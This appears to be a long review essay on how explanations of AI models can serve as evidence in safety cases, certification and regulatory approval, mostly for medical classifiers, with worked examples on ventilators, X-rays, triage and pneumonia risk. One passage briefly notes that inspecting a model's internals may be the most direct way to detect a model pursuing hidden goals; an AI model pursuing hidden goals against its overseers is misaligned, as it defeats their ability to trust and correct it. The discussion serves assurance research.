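The usefulness of a correct proof depends on which property it proves. A verifier might prove that the pixels of a laterality marker are sufficient for a pneumonia flag. This would be valuable to the developer, but it wouldn't help a radiologist decide which flags to believe, because a sufficient set can be proved for a false alarm as well as for a correct flag. The proof also wouldn't show what the network detected in those pixels.

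The exact property being guaranteed also matters. For image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues mainly checked whether the circuit's score for the correct class stayed within 2 or 5 points of the network's. A circuit can pass that test and still rank another class first. They also tried requiring the circuit and the network to rank the same class first, which is closer to what a user would expect "agreement" to mean.

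A proof about a network's mathematical description might also not hold exactly for the version a hospital runs. In the three-site X-ray study, moving one classifier to a different computer changed some of its decisions. The verifier is software too, and an assessor would want evidence that it works before accepting its results.

Supporters of proof can rightly answer part of this by pointing out that a formal property is written down. An assessor can therefore object that the tolerance is too generous, the region too small or the question irrelevant, and ask for a different proof. An assessor given a heatmap would first have to find out what claim the heatmap is meant to support.

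## The view that explanations can be graded evidence in a safety case

Engineers approve a jet engine on the basis of a safety case, which combines calculations, test results, inspection records and expert judgement, but seldom a mathematical proof that the engine is safe. Many safety engineers would treat explanations of AI systems as evidence of the same kind. On this view, an explanation needs only as much assurance as the safety case's reliance on it requires. A heatmap needs very little if a developer just uses it to get ideas for tests, but a lot if it replaces a test.

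The principle is older than AI. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) count "risk proportionality" among the long-established norms of safety assurance. They work at the University of York, which has produced much of the research on safety cases for machine learning.

Part of the view's appeal is that an explanation that suggests a fault is easier to check than one that suggests none. If a heatmap suggests that an X-ray classifier relies on laterality markers, the developer can swap the markers and see whether the output changes. The heatmap can be useful even if the method behind it is unreliable, because the swap supplies the evidence. A reassuring heatmap is harder to follow up because it doesn't show which of many possible shortcuts to test, so an explanation needs much stronger support to rule out a fault than to justify testing for one.

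Proofs can also count as evidence under this view. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, sort evidence into seven families, including formal methods, expert judgement, field data and "mechanistic" evidence about a model's internals. Developers can include a certified explanation in the safety case if they have one. Otherwise, they must show that the remaining evidence is strong enough.

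### A safety case for taking patients off a ventilator

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A common format has three elements: a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false; evidence, which establishes facts; and an argument, which explains why those facts support the claim.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, built part of a safety case for a neural network that reads 25 facts about a patient in intensive care. It predicts whether the patient will be ready to come off the ventilator within the next hour. A patient who comes off too early may urgently need the breathing tube back, and one who stays on too long risks pneumonia. The top claim is that the network meets its safety requirement, timely prediction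 of readiness. Below it are claims about the data, the choice of algorithm, the training and the finished model. One branch, slightly simplified and with a counter-argument added, looks like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The network has learned a valid clinical association |
| Argument | The inputs with the most influence are ones that doctors use, and inputs that shouldn't matter have little influence |
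| Evidence | A ranking of inputs from DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method, with support from the medical literature and clinicians |
| Counter-argument | The ranking could match doctors' expectations without describing the network |

Safety engineers often call such a counter-argument a defeater. The developer has to answer it or record it as a remaining doubt.

The ranking put the patient's level of sedation first, followed by the oxygen concentration, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Jia and colleagues answer part of the counter-argument by separately claiming that DeepLIFT was a reasonable choice, because it copes with sudden jumps in the network's gradients and still gives credit to inputs whose effect has levelled off. These are reasons to expect the method to work in general, but they don't show whether it worked on this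 network. DeepLIFT also compares each patient with a reference, which here is an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded value of every input. As with the refused loan, another reference could change the ranking.

A second branch uses counterfactuals as evidence that the network is robust, meaning that small changes in the input don't flip its prediction. For one patient, the software found three sets of changes that would turn "continue ventilation" into "ready", and the smallest set changed five inputs. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness for that patient, but acknowledge that one patient isn't enough. Even for that patient, only an exhaustive search or a proof could rule out that fewer than five changes would flip the prediction.

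The counterfactuals may be more useful as a warning. All three sets changed the ventilator's mode, lowered one pressure setting to the same value and added a successful breathing trial. Doctors do these things when they already think a patient is nearly ready. The network's predictions may therefore depend partly on the doctors' preparations instead of the patient's condition. If so, the network would add less than its accuracy suggests. An assessor could check this by testing it on patients whose doctors had not yet begun to prepare them.

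The team also used an explanation to choose the training data. Some patients had needed the tube back within 48 hours, and including them might teach the network that they had been ready. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, and picked a test case on which the two disagreed and the second was right. It then estimated how each training case affected the error on that test case:

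I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the network's error, ∇L is the rate at which the error on test case *t* or training case *z* changes with the network's weights, and H measures how sharply the total training error curves. A positive value means that giving *z* more weight would increase the error on *t*. Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were patients who had needed the tube back, so the team left that group out. The decision makes medical sense, but the evidence comes from one case that the team chose because the networks disagreed on it. Comparing both networks on many such patients would be more direct.

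Jia and colleagues don't claim that all this justifies using the network on patients. They expect clinical trials will often be needed too, and conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves.

### Patterns for the argument

Developers don't have to invent the structure of a safety case each time. AMLAS, which York researchers published as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), combines reusable argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety work, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. England's NHS has added *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*. Jia and colleagues think AMLAS sets out objectives well but gives too little detail on how to meet them, and they propose their use of explanations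 as one way to supply it.

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a pattern specifically for explanations. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. To support this claim, the developer argues that the method is right, that the explanation reaches the right people at the right time and in the right setting, and that they can understand its format. To show that the method is right, the developer argues that it provides the type of explanation the claim needs and is faithful enough for the context.

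Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a system from the AI company DeepMind that detects eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to recommend a diagnosis and referral. Clinicians can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own work. Ward and Habli call the map faithful by definition because it is part of the computation. They are right about the map, and inspecting it gives clinicians a chance to notice mistakes in it. But the map doesn't show how the second network gets from the tissues to the diagnosis, so it can't support a claim about that step.

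The pattern leaves the developer to set the required level of faithfulness. Ward and Habli also warn that even an explanation with high measured fidelity can mislead, because several very different explanations may fit the model equally well.

### How much a reassuring explanation is worth

Probability theory gives one way to fill in the blank. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a classifier relies on a dangerous shortcut. In trials on models with and without planted shortcuts, heatmaps revealed 60% of the shortcuts and raised a false alarm for 20% of the sound models. If the heatmaps for the new classifier show nothing wrong, the chance of a shortcut falls to:

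0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 18%

If the heatmaps do show a shortcut, the chance rises to about 56%. A reassuring result is therefore some evidence that the model is sound, but it would be a poor reason to cancel other tests. If heatmaps showed a shortcut equally often for sound and unsound models, a reassuring result would leave the chance at 30%, however convincing they looked.

A second method with the same rates would lower the chance further to about 10%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first method's. If both miss the same shortcuts, the second adds nothing. A safety case that lists SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM as three items of evidence may therefore have little more support than if it listed only one of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) covers the wider problem of how to account for doubts about individual items when assessing confidence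 in the top claim.

The calculation also shows the main weakness of the graded view. Developers need some idea of how often an explanation method is wrong before they can give its explanations a weight, and they rarely have one. Proportionality means they need less validation, but they still need some when the explanation is supposed to reassure someone.

### When an explainer counts as a tool

Safety-critical industries already have practices for deciding how far to trust imperfect evidence, and several might transfer to explanations. One is tool qualification, which establishes whether developers can rely on software such as a compiler or an automatic test checker. In aviation, DO-178C determines when a tool needs qualification and DO-330 describes how to qualify it. Qualification is necessary if the tool replaces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output. The qualification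 level, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5, depends on whether the tool could put an error into the aircraft's software or only fail to detect one, and on how critical that software is.

ISO 26262, the standard on faults in road vehicles, uses three tool confidence levels (TCLs). A developer first considers whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce a safety-related error or let one through, and then how likely someone is to prevent or catch the malfunction. TCL1 requires no qualification, and TCL3 requires the most.

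Suppose the same heatmap software serves a network that finds runways, in a level C aircraft system, and a network that finds stop signals for a car. Its classification would depend on what people do with it:

| Use | Aircraft | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging: engineers look for ideas and still run every planned test | No qualification | TCL1, since the tests should catch a mistake |
| Replacing tests: engineers skip tests because the heatmaps look right | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the system were level A or B | TCL3, if nothing else would catch a mistake |
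| Live display: the crew or driver sees the heatmap | Part of the aircraft's software, so DO-178C applies directly | Part of the vehicle, so the rules for its own software apply |

The second use gets the least demanding aviation level but the most demanding automotive one. Aviation rules are relatively light for tools that can only miss errors, while the ISO 26262 level depends more on whether anyone else would notice those errors. In the third use, the software is no longer a tool, so the manufacturer has to analyse what happens if the display fails, as for any other instrument.

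The main obstacle is that qualification requires a definition of correct output. A compiler's output is correct if the machine code does what the source code specifies. "The heatmap highlights what mattered" is too vague to test. The developer could require the software to calculate the Grad-CAM formula accurately, which is easy to test but would qualify only the arithmetic. A more useful requirement might be that covering the highlighted patches lowers the runway score more than covering random patches of the same size, in a stated share of images from the intended conditions. The tool would then be qualified only for that claim. Certified explanations suit qualification better because "these features are sufficient" is a definite statement that is either true or false.

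ISO 26262 also lets developers cite a history of successful use. This works for a compiler because its faults tend to make programs fail. A false heatmap may cause no visible failure, so years without complaints are weak evidence that a heatmap method is correct.

### Credibility for a stated purpose

Engineers often use computer simulations to evaluate medical devices, for example to predict whether a stent will crack after years of heartbeats. ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, helps them decide how much evidence such a simulation needs. They first state the question the simulation is meant to answer and the simulation's context of use. They then estimate the risk of relying on the simulation from how much it influences the decision, compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The higher the risk, the more rigorously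 they must compare the simulation with physical tests.

This is the closest existing procedure to the graded view. For the X-ray classifier, the question might be whether it relies on laterality markers at a particular group of hospitals. If the developer also swaps the markers in thousands of radiographs, the heatmaps have little influence and need little validation. If the heatmaps are the only evidence, they have high influence, and the developer must compare them with something else, most obviously the results of a marker swap.

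The procedure is less convincing when the developer wants to rely on heatmaps for cases outside the comparison. Engineers can extend a stent simulation to a slightly different stent because the same physics applies to both. There is no comparable law for heatmaps, so a method that correctly reveals markers may not reveal reliance on the make of the X-ray machine. The developer would have to validate the method for each kind of shortcut, which is impossible for shortcuts nobody has thought of.

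The FDA adopted much of this approach in its 2023 guidance on simulations in device submissions, which covers models based on physics or other first principles but not purely data-driven ones. In January 2025 the agency proposed a similar scheme, with the same two risk factors, for AI that produces evidence about drugs. Neither document describes how to validate an explanation method, though a developer could borrow the structure.

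### Wrong, missing and late explanations

Once an explanation is on a screen, its failures belong in the hazard analysis. Suppose a hospital displays reasons beside the ventilator network's predictions:

| Failure | Possible harm | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong: the display gives "patient alert" as the reason, but the network relied on the ventilator's mode | The doctor accepts a premature prediction, and the patient urgently needs the tube back | Change the stated factor and rerun the network; hide the reason if the score hardly moves |
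| Missing: no reason appears | The doctor ignores a correct prediction, and the patient stays on the ventilator too long | Say that no reason is available, and train staff to use their normal checklist |
| Late: the reason describes the patient's condition an hour ago | The doctor acts on outdated information | Show the time of the data, and remove old reasons automatically |

Missing and late explanations are ordinary engineering problems. The hospital can count them, set a limit and test the controls. Rerunning the network is only a partial control for wrong explanations, because it has the same limits here as it had for the refused loan. The hospital would also struggle to estimate how often explanations are wrong.

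The failures may not be independent either. If the network errs in 5% of cases and doctors who read its explanations miss one error in ten, 0.5% of cases would go wrong unnoticed. But the one-in-ten figure must come from cases in which the network erred. If explanations are most persuasive in those cases, a figure from ordinary cases will be too low. Feakins and colleagues say the usual priority is to remove a hazard if possible and otherwise to reduce it. Removing the display would eliminate all three failures, so the developer should be able to show that the display's benefits justify keeping it.

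### Independent verification

Developers tend to overlook their own mistakes, so many standards require someone else to check critical work. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties examine whether a safety case is complete and consistent, and whether its evidence is authentic. For an explanation method, the checker would need the model, the data, the code and every setting. Repeating the developer's calculation would catch an altered file or a programming error. To find out whether the explanations are true, the checker would have to try to make the method fail, for example by secretly training a version of the model to rely on a shortcut and seeing whether the developer's method finds it.

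Current certification practice doesn't prepare people well for this. Two experts interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to a standard, and assume that the evidence itself is correct. That assumption is usually reasonable for a crash test record, but a manufacturer using an explanation method can submit false evidence without knowing it. Fresz and colleagues note that someone must then take responsibility. Either manufacturers guarantee that the explanations are correct, which they can hardly do at present, or certifiers learn enough about the methods to judge for themselves.

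Running a second explanation method is a poor substitute for an independent checker. Different methods often give different explanations of the same output, and disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Agreement is reassuring only if the methods don't share a weakness.

### After the model is retrained

An explanation describes one version of a model, so Jia and colleagues recommend regenerating explanations after every update. The developer should record the exact model, the software that explains it, the reference inputs and any random seed, so an investigator can reproduce what a doctor saw.

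Generating new explanations for a retrained model doesn't show that the explanation method still works. A retrained ventilator network might combine its inputs in a way that DeepLIFT handles badly, yet the new ranking could look as sensible as the old one. The developer should repeat the tests that originally justified trusting the method, or at least those that support an important claim. Medical device manufacturers can already ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance. Such a plan could include these tests and the minimum result required to display explanations.

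The practice fails when the developer doesn't control the model. Lee and colleagues observe that many AI applications depend on language models that another company owns and may update without notice. Unless the supplier agrees to keep a fixed version available, the developer can't claim in the safety case that the explanations it tested describe the model in use. Frequent retraining causes a milder version of the problem, since each round of checks takes time and the developer will be tempted to skip some.

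### Incident reports and withdrawal

Aviation and medicine also learn from failures after approval. Airlines report dangerous occurrences, and device manufacturers report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Regulators and manufacturers can then restrict or withdraw a product. To do the same for explanations, a hospital would have to store what the display showed along with the prediction and the model version. Staff would need a way to report a suspicious explanation even if nobody came to harm. The safety case should also state what happens if the manufacturer switches the explanations off. If the system isn't safe without them, the manufacturer has to withdraw the whole system.

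The weak point is that false explanations are hard to detect. A nurse can see that a pump has stopped, but not that the reason on a screen is false. If a doctor accepts a bad prediction because of a persuasive explanation, the report may record only the doctor's error. Reports will therefore undercount false explanations, probably by a wide margin, and an absence of reports will be weak evidence that the explanations are true. Hospitals or manufacturers could partly compensate by regularly testing a random sample of stored explanations against the stored model. This would find some failures before anyone was hurt, though only those the test could detect.

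### What practitioners said in 2024

From January to March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 people who knew about both explainable AI and AI certification. All of them considered transparency important, but they mostly saw explanations as a way to find errors, check whether a model was plausible and help specialists talk to each other. Many used SHAP because it was free and easy, although they knew it had been criticized and doubted its reliability. Projects had failed because users couldn't understand the explanations, experts had no time to look at them, or nobody knew enough to check a correlation that the method had found.

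They fell into two groups on certification. Some expected explanations to have little influence, either because certification would rely on performance thresholds instead or because explanation methods could never be robust enough for complex systems. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that anything that finds defects early belongs in the process. Even this second group generally described explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Nearly all of them, across both groups, doubted that anyone could measure explainability properly, at least without user studies.

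One interviewee explained that engineers usually assume that one test stands for a whole class of similar inputs, and that a competent programmer won't produce completely unpredictable errors. Neither assumption holds for a trained network. This supports the use of explanations in principle, since an accurate account of how the network works might show which inputs really are similar, though the account would have to get a lot right.

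The participants came from the researchers' own contacts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so the study records informed opinion in one region at one time. Fresz and colleagues suggest that more interviews with similar experts would change little, but that is hard to know from 15 interviews. In a later paper, *AI Certification*, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber combine these interviews with an earlier study of how German companies document AI. They conclude that certification will rest mainly on analysing the process by which developers build a system, with explanations and formal verification as aids. They agree with the York researchers that explanations can contribute, but give explanations a smaller role than the ventilator case does.

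### Safety cases that justify a decision already made

Critics object that a safety case encourages people to collect reasons for a conclusion they have already reached. Engineers call the result "paper safety". In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

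Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the danger. They report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would rather developers concentrate on gathering evidence. They answer that a proper safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired, rather than being written just before release to justify it. Engineers identify hazards early, change the design in response, and record the risks that remain and who accepted them. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash during tests.

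This is a good account of how safety cases ought to work, but it doesn't show that organisations under commercial pressure will follow it. The Nimrod case was also supposed to be a serious search for hazards. Explanations make the problem worse because developers can try several methods, reference inputs and settings, then file the most reassuring result without lying.

A developer can limit this by choosing the method and settings in advance, reporting every run, and letting someone who doesn't gain from the system's release decide whether to release it. The developer can also write down beforehand which results would count against the claim. In the ventilator case, a high rank for ethnicity would have raised an alarm. The high rank for the ventilator's mode counted as support, although it could also mean that the network was copying the doctors. If nobody decides in advance how to interpret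 the rankings, almost any plausible one will pass.

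## The view that approval should not depend on explaining an opaque model

A regulator who can't tell true explanations from plausible ones could stop asking for explanations of opaque models. Two groups of researchers recommend this for opposite reasons. One would approve an opaque model that performs well enough in tests, whether or not anyone can explain it. The other thinks high-stakes decisions should be made with readable models instead.

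### Aspirin, lithium and black boxes

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for judging a model by its tested performance in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is still uncertain. They kept using both drugs because patients got better. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where the theory of loads and materials is complete enough for an engineer to explain why a bridge will stand. Medical theory is far less complete, so the result of a good trial is often more reliable than the theory that is supposed to explain it.

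Failed theories support this argument better than successful drugs do. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at risk of lung cancer, but stopped a large trial early because people who took them got the disease more often than those who did not. Requiring an explanation for every treatment would not have prevented either mistake, since both treatments had a convincing explanation.

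London would therefore restrict each model to tasks on which its accuracy has been measured, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and audit it after release. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this position reliabilism and describes its rationale as holding models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. London also warns that a general preference for simpler models could kill people if those models miss more disease.

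Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. For example, only trained specialists may operate a radiography machine, because someone has to understand how it can fail. They also argue that explanation complements testing, since trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation might expose an implausible model before anyone tries it on patients.

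The comparison with drugs has another weakness. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, and patients' bodies respond to it in broadly similar ways, but a model's performance can depend on the scanner, the local patients and how staff fill in forms. The X-ray classifier that missed nearly all the lung oedema at Stanford is an extreme example. Testing a model at one hospital therefore gives weaker evidence about its performance elsewhere than a drug trial would, though this doesn't make explanations necessary.

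### Explanations for one patient

Explanations are optional under London's argument. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, who study machine learning in medicine, went further in 2021, arguing that explanations of single decisions offer doctors false hope. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanation methods can help people who study a model over many cases, but not a doctor with one patient. The doctor often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense for that patient and has to rely on intuition.

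Suppose a heatmap highlights the base of the left lung. The network may have detected fluid there, or it may have responded to a tube or the edge of a rib. A developer with thousands of heatmaps might notice that the highlighting follows the tubes and then test whether the network is responding to them. A doctor who sees one heatmap will probably assume that the network detected what a doctor would look for. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

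Ghassemi would rather tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because it learned from a different population. She objects to explanations at the bedside, but the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk she gave in 2020, adds that she supports using explanations to audit models for flaws and bias.

Cinà and colleagues answer that the argument applies mostly to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. A doctor knows what a blood glucose reading means and can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a warning. That is true, but the doctor still can't tell whether the model used the reading. A false explanation that cites glucose may be more persuasive than a false heatmap because it is easier to understand.

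### Approving a use instead of a model

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme for approving models based on tested performance. The fallacy is the belief that approval should depend on understanding a model's internals. They argue that such understanding is unnecessary if people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient if nobody monitors the model or answers for its mistakes.

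Part of their argument is that AI is often good at one task and bad at a similar one. They cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a problem beyond the AI's abilities. They therefore argue that approval should cover a particular use, with a named organisation responsible for it. They compare this with how society licenses surgeons, who have to pass exams, work within a defined role, face liability and accept that their licence can be withdrawn, but don't have to supply a theory of how their brains work.

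Konrad and colleagues count interpretability, or evidence about a model's internals, as one of four kinds of evidence, alongside tests of behaviour, independent review, and advice from experts and the people affected. They doubt that it is enough, partly because in one clinical triage experiment a model's outputs often failed to reflect hazards that researchers could detect in its internals. But they accept that inspecting the internals is probably the most direct way to detect a model that pursues hidden goals, and that such evidence is necessary wherever nothing else is reliable. A regulator who suspected hidden goals would then need an explanation of the model.

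### Verification Coverage for a triage tool

They propose to report the conditions for approval as "Verification Coverage", which has six components. Each component scores 1 if it is present and documented well enough, and 0 otherwise. The table applies these components to a hypothetical tool that predicts which patients in an emergency department need urgent treatment.

| Component | What it asks | What the hospital has | Score |
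|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Coverage | How much of the real use falls within the approved use? | The tool is approved for adults, who make up 98% of the patients it scores | 1 |
| Verifier Strength | Can anyone check the outputs? | A prospective study compared the predictions with which patients turned out to need urgent treatment | 1 |
| Monitoring Maturity | Would anyone detect failures and drift after release? | Staff look at average accuracy when somebody complains | 0 |
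| Accountability Clarity | Is a named party responsible? | The department's medical director | 1 |
| Contestability | Can the people affected get reasons and appeal? | Patients can ask a senior nurse to reassess them and explain the result, and the hospital records response times and outcomes | 1 |
| Revocation Readiness | Are there rules for restricting or withdrawing the tool? | The director must switch it off within an hour if it misses too many urgent patients | 1 |

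The weakest component decides:

VC_min = min(1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) = 0

The hospital can't use the tool until it improves its monitoring, even though the average score is 83%. Konrad and colleagues allow an evaluator to publish a weighted average alongside the six scores, but never instead of them. A perfect profile only allows an authority to consider the tool and doesn't guarantee approval.

The rule stops a developer from offsetting missing monitoring with an impressive trial, which makes sense because the components depend on one another. The director's duty to switch off the tool is of little use if nobody counts the urgent patients it misses, so the score of 1 for revocation is generous. But the scheme doesn't define the boundary between 0 and 1. If the tool is dangerous for children, 98% may be too low for Domain Coverage, and two evaluators could disagree on that score and reach opposite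 decisions.

Contestability also creates a need for explanations, because patients are supposed to get reasons. In triage, the nurse can examine the patient again and give reasons for the new assessment without explaining the tool's score. A lender has less freedom, because American law requires it to give the reasons it actually used. Konrad and colleagues cite refusal notices and counterfactuals as proof that people can contest opaque decisions. But a notice about an opaque model is accurate only if the method used to produce the notice is accurate, so in credit their scheme still depends on the kind of evidence about explanations that it was meant to make unnecessary.

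### Performance after release

Tests before release can't guarantee performance afterwards. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds of change. The triage tool might start to receive older patients (covariate shift). A flu season might raise the share of urgent patients (label shift). Or new treatment guidelines might change which patients count as urgent, even though the patients are no different (concept drift).

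They recommend formal tests with known error rates in place of occasional checks by clinicians. If M is the tool's performance and τ the largest acceptable drop, the hospital compares two hypotheses:

H₀: M_before − M_after ≤ τ

H₁: M_before − M_after > τ

Suppose the tool caught 90% of 1,000 urgent patients before release, and the hospital accepts a drop of up to 5 points. After release, it catches 162 of the next 200 urgent patients, or 81%. The drop is 9 points, but a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.09, so at the usual 5% level the hospital can't yet conclude that the true drop exceeds 5 points. If the rate stays the same through 400 urgent patients, the p-value falls to about 0.03 and the alarm goes off. By then the tool has missed 76 urgent patients, about 36 more than it would have at its old rate.

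The example assumes that the hospital knows which patients were urgent. If the tool sends someone home who then collapses and goes to another hospital, the first hospital may never find out. Dolin and colleagues identify this shortage of confirmed outcomes as a central unsolved problem. They also warn that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. A regulator who relies on performance would therefore have to be cautious when monitoring shows no problem, especially where outcomes arrive late or not at all.

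Konrad and colleagues support their emphasis on monitoring with a figure from a 2024 scoping review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices (9.0%) had a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Dolin and colleagues restate this as 9% of the tools including a surveillance *plan*, which is easier to produce than a prospective study, and Konrad and colleagues cite them for a similar claim later in their own paper. The original figure shows that public evidence of prospective monitoring is rare, but manufacturers may monitor some of the other 91% without mentioning it in a public document.

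Evidence from before release is also limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices. Nearly half (46.7%) reported no study design, six reported a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes. A later study searched trial registries and publications for 1,357 devices. It linked 34 to registered prospective trials and found only three that had been tested on outcomes such as death or readmission. Its researchers cautioned that the FDA has other information it doesn't publish, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* (2026).

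Devices with better clinical evidence may have fewer problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. But only 43 of the 903 devices were recalled, and the difference may partly reflect the type of device, since those that combined software with hardware were recalled at a much higher rate than standalone software. Recalls are also a poor measure of whether a model's performance has declined, because many concern hardware or ordinary software faults. The FDA's database of adverse events is not an adequate substitute. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, it omits the main risks of AI devices, such as whether the training data represented the patients.

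London asked for trials and continuing audits, so none of this refutes him. It shows that approving systems based on their performance, as he describes it, would be much stricter than current American practice.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

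This is a good argument against using a simple model to stand in for a complex one, but it doesn't cover every explanation. A statement such as "These three factors were enough for the refusal" can be true without describing the rest of the model, and a verifier can sometimes prove it. Rudin's more important claim is that opacity often brings no benefit. When the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure, many different models usually predict about equally well. The larger that group, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read.

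Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. A readable rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. Konrad and colleagues likewise report that COMPAS did no better than a simple model with two features. The comparison shows that complexity and secrecy added little accuracy here, but COMPAS is not very accurate, so matching it is not a demanding test.

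Rudin proposed two policies. The stricter one would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A developer would then have to look for a readable model before claiming that none is good enough.

### The rule about asthma

In the 1990s, a research project in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a separate system that learned readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Doctors knew asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. These patients had died less often than others because the hospitals sent them straight to intensive care,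 where the treatment worked well.

The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to send people with asthma home would have endangered them. The team suspected that the network had learned it from the same data. The team could have corrected that pattern but couldn't know how many others it had missed, so it chose a less accurate but more readable model.

Rich Caruana, who had worked on the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015. They used data on about 14,000 patients and an additive model, which has a graph showing how each factor changes the risk and a few more graphs for pairs of factors. The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chest pain or heart disease, probably because they also got faster treatment. Doctors could see each graph and correct it without retraining the rest of the model.

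Ordinary testing would probably have missed the mistake. The test patients came from the same hospitals, so those with asthma had also received intensive care and survived. A model with the dangerous rule would have predicted their survival correctly and scored higher as a result.

London draws a different conclusion from the same case. He argues that the model correctly predicted the chance of death under existing treatment, and that the mistake was using it to judge how sick patients would be without that treatment. Restricting the model to the question it was tested on would have prevented the harm. This is correct, but someone first has to notice that the two questions differ. The readable rule made the difference obvious. A prospective trial could also have revealed it, but some patients with asthma might have been sent home in the process.

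### How much accuracy readable models lose

The answer depends mostly on the data. Several comparisons below use AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who had the outcome than for a random patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Readable or partly readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | Additive model, AUC 0.858 | Random forest, AUC 0.846 |
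| Return to hospital within 30 days | Additive model, AUC 0.783 | LogitBoost, AUC 0.784 |
| Stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat | Rule list, AUC 0.756 | Random forest, AUC 0.774 |
| Severity of arthritis from a knee X-ray | Network with named concepts, error 0.418 | Ordinary network, error 0.441 |
| Bird species from a photograph | Network with prototypes, 79.2% correct | Ordinary network, 82.3% correct |

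The first two rows come from Caruana's 2015 paper. Letham and colleagues wrote the rule list for stroke, which Cinà and colleagues describe as matching the most accurate algorithms. In this comparison it was slightly behind them, but ahead of CHADS₂ (0.721), a score doctors were already using.

Larger studies of tabular data have found similar results. In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common models on 20 public datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Newer opaque models are also improving, so the accuracy gap could grow again. That year, Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, outperformed carefully tuned rivals on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Averages over public datasets also can't show how much accuracy a particular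 hospital would lose by choosing a readable model, so Rudin's proposal to compare models on the task itself is sensible.

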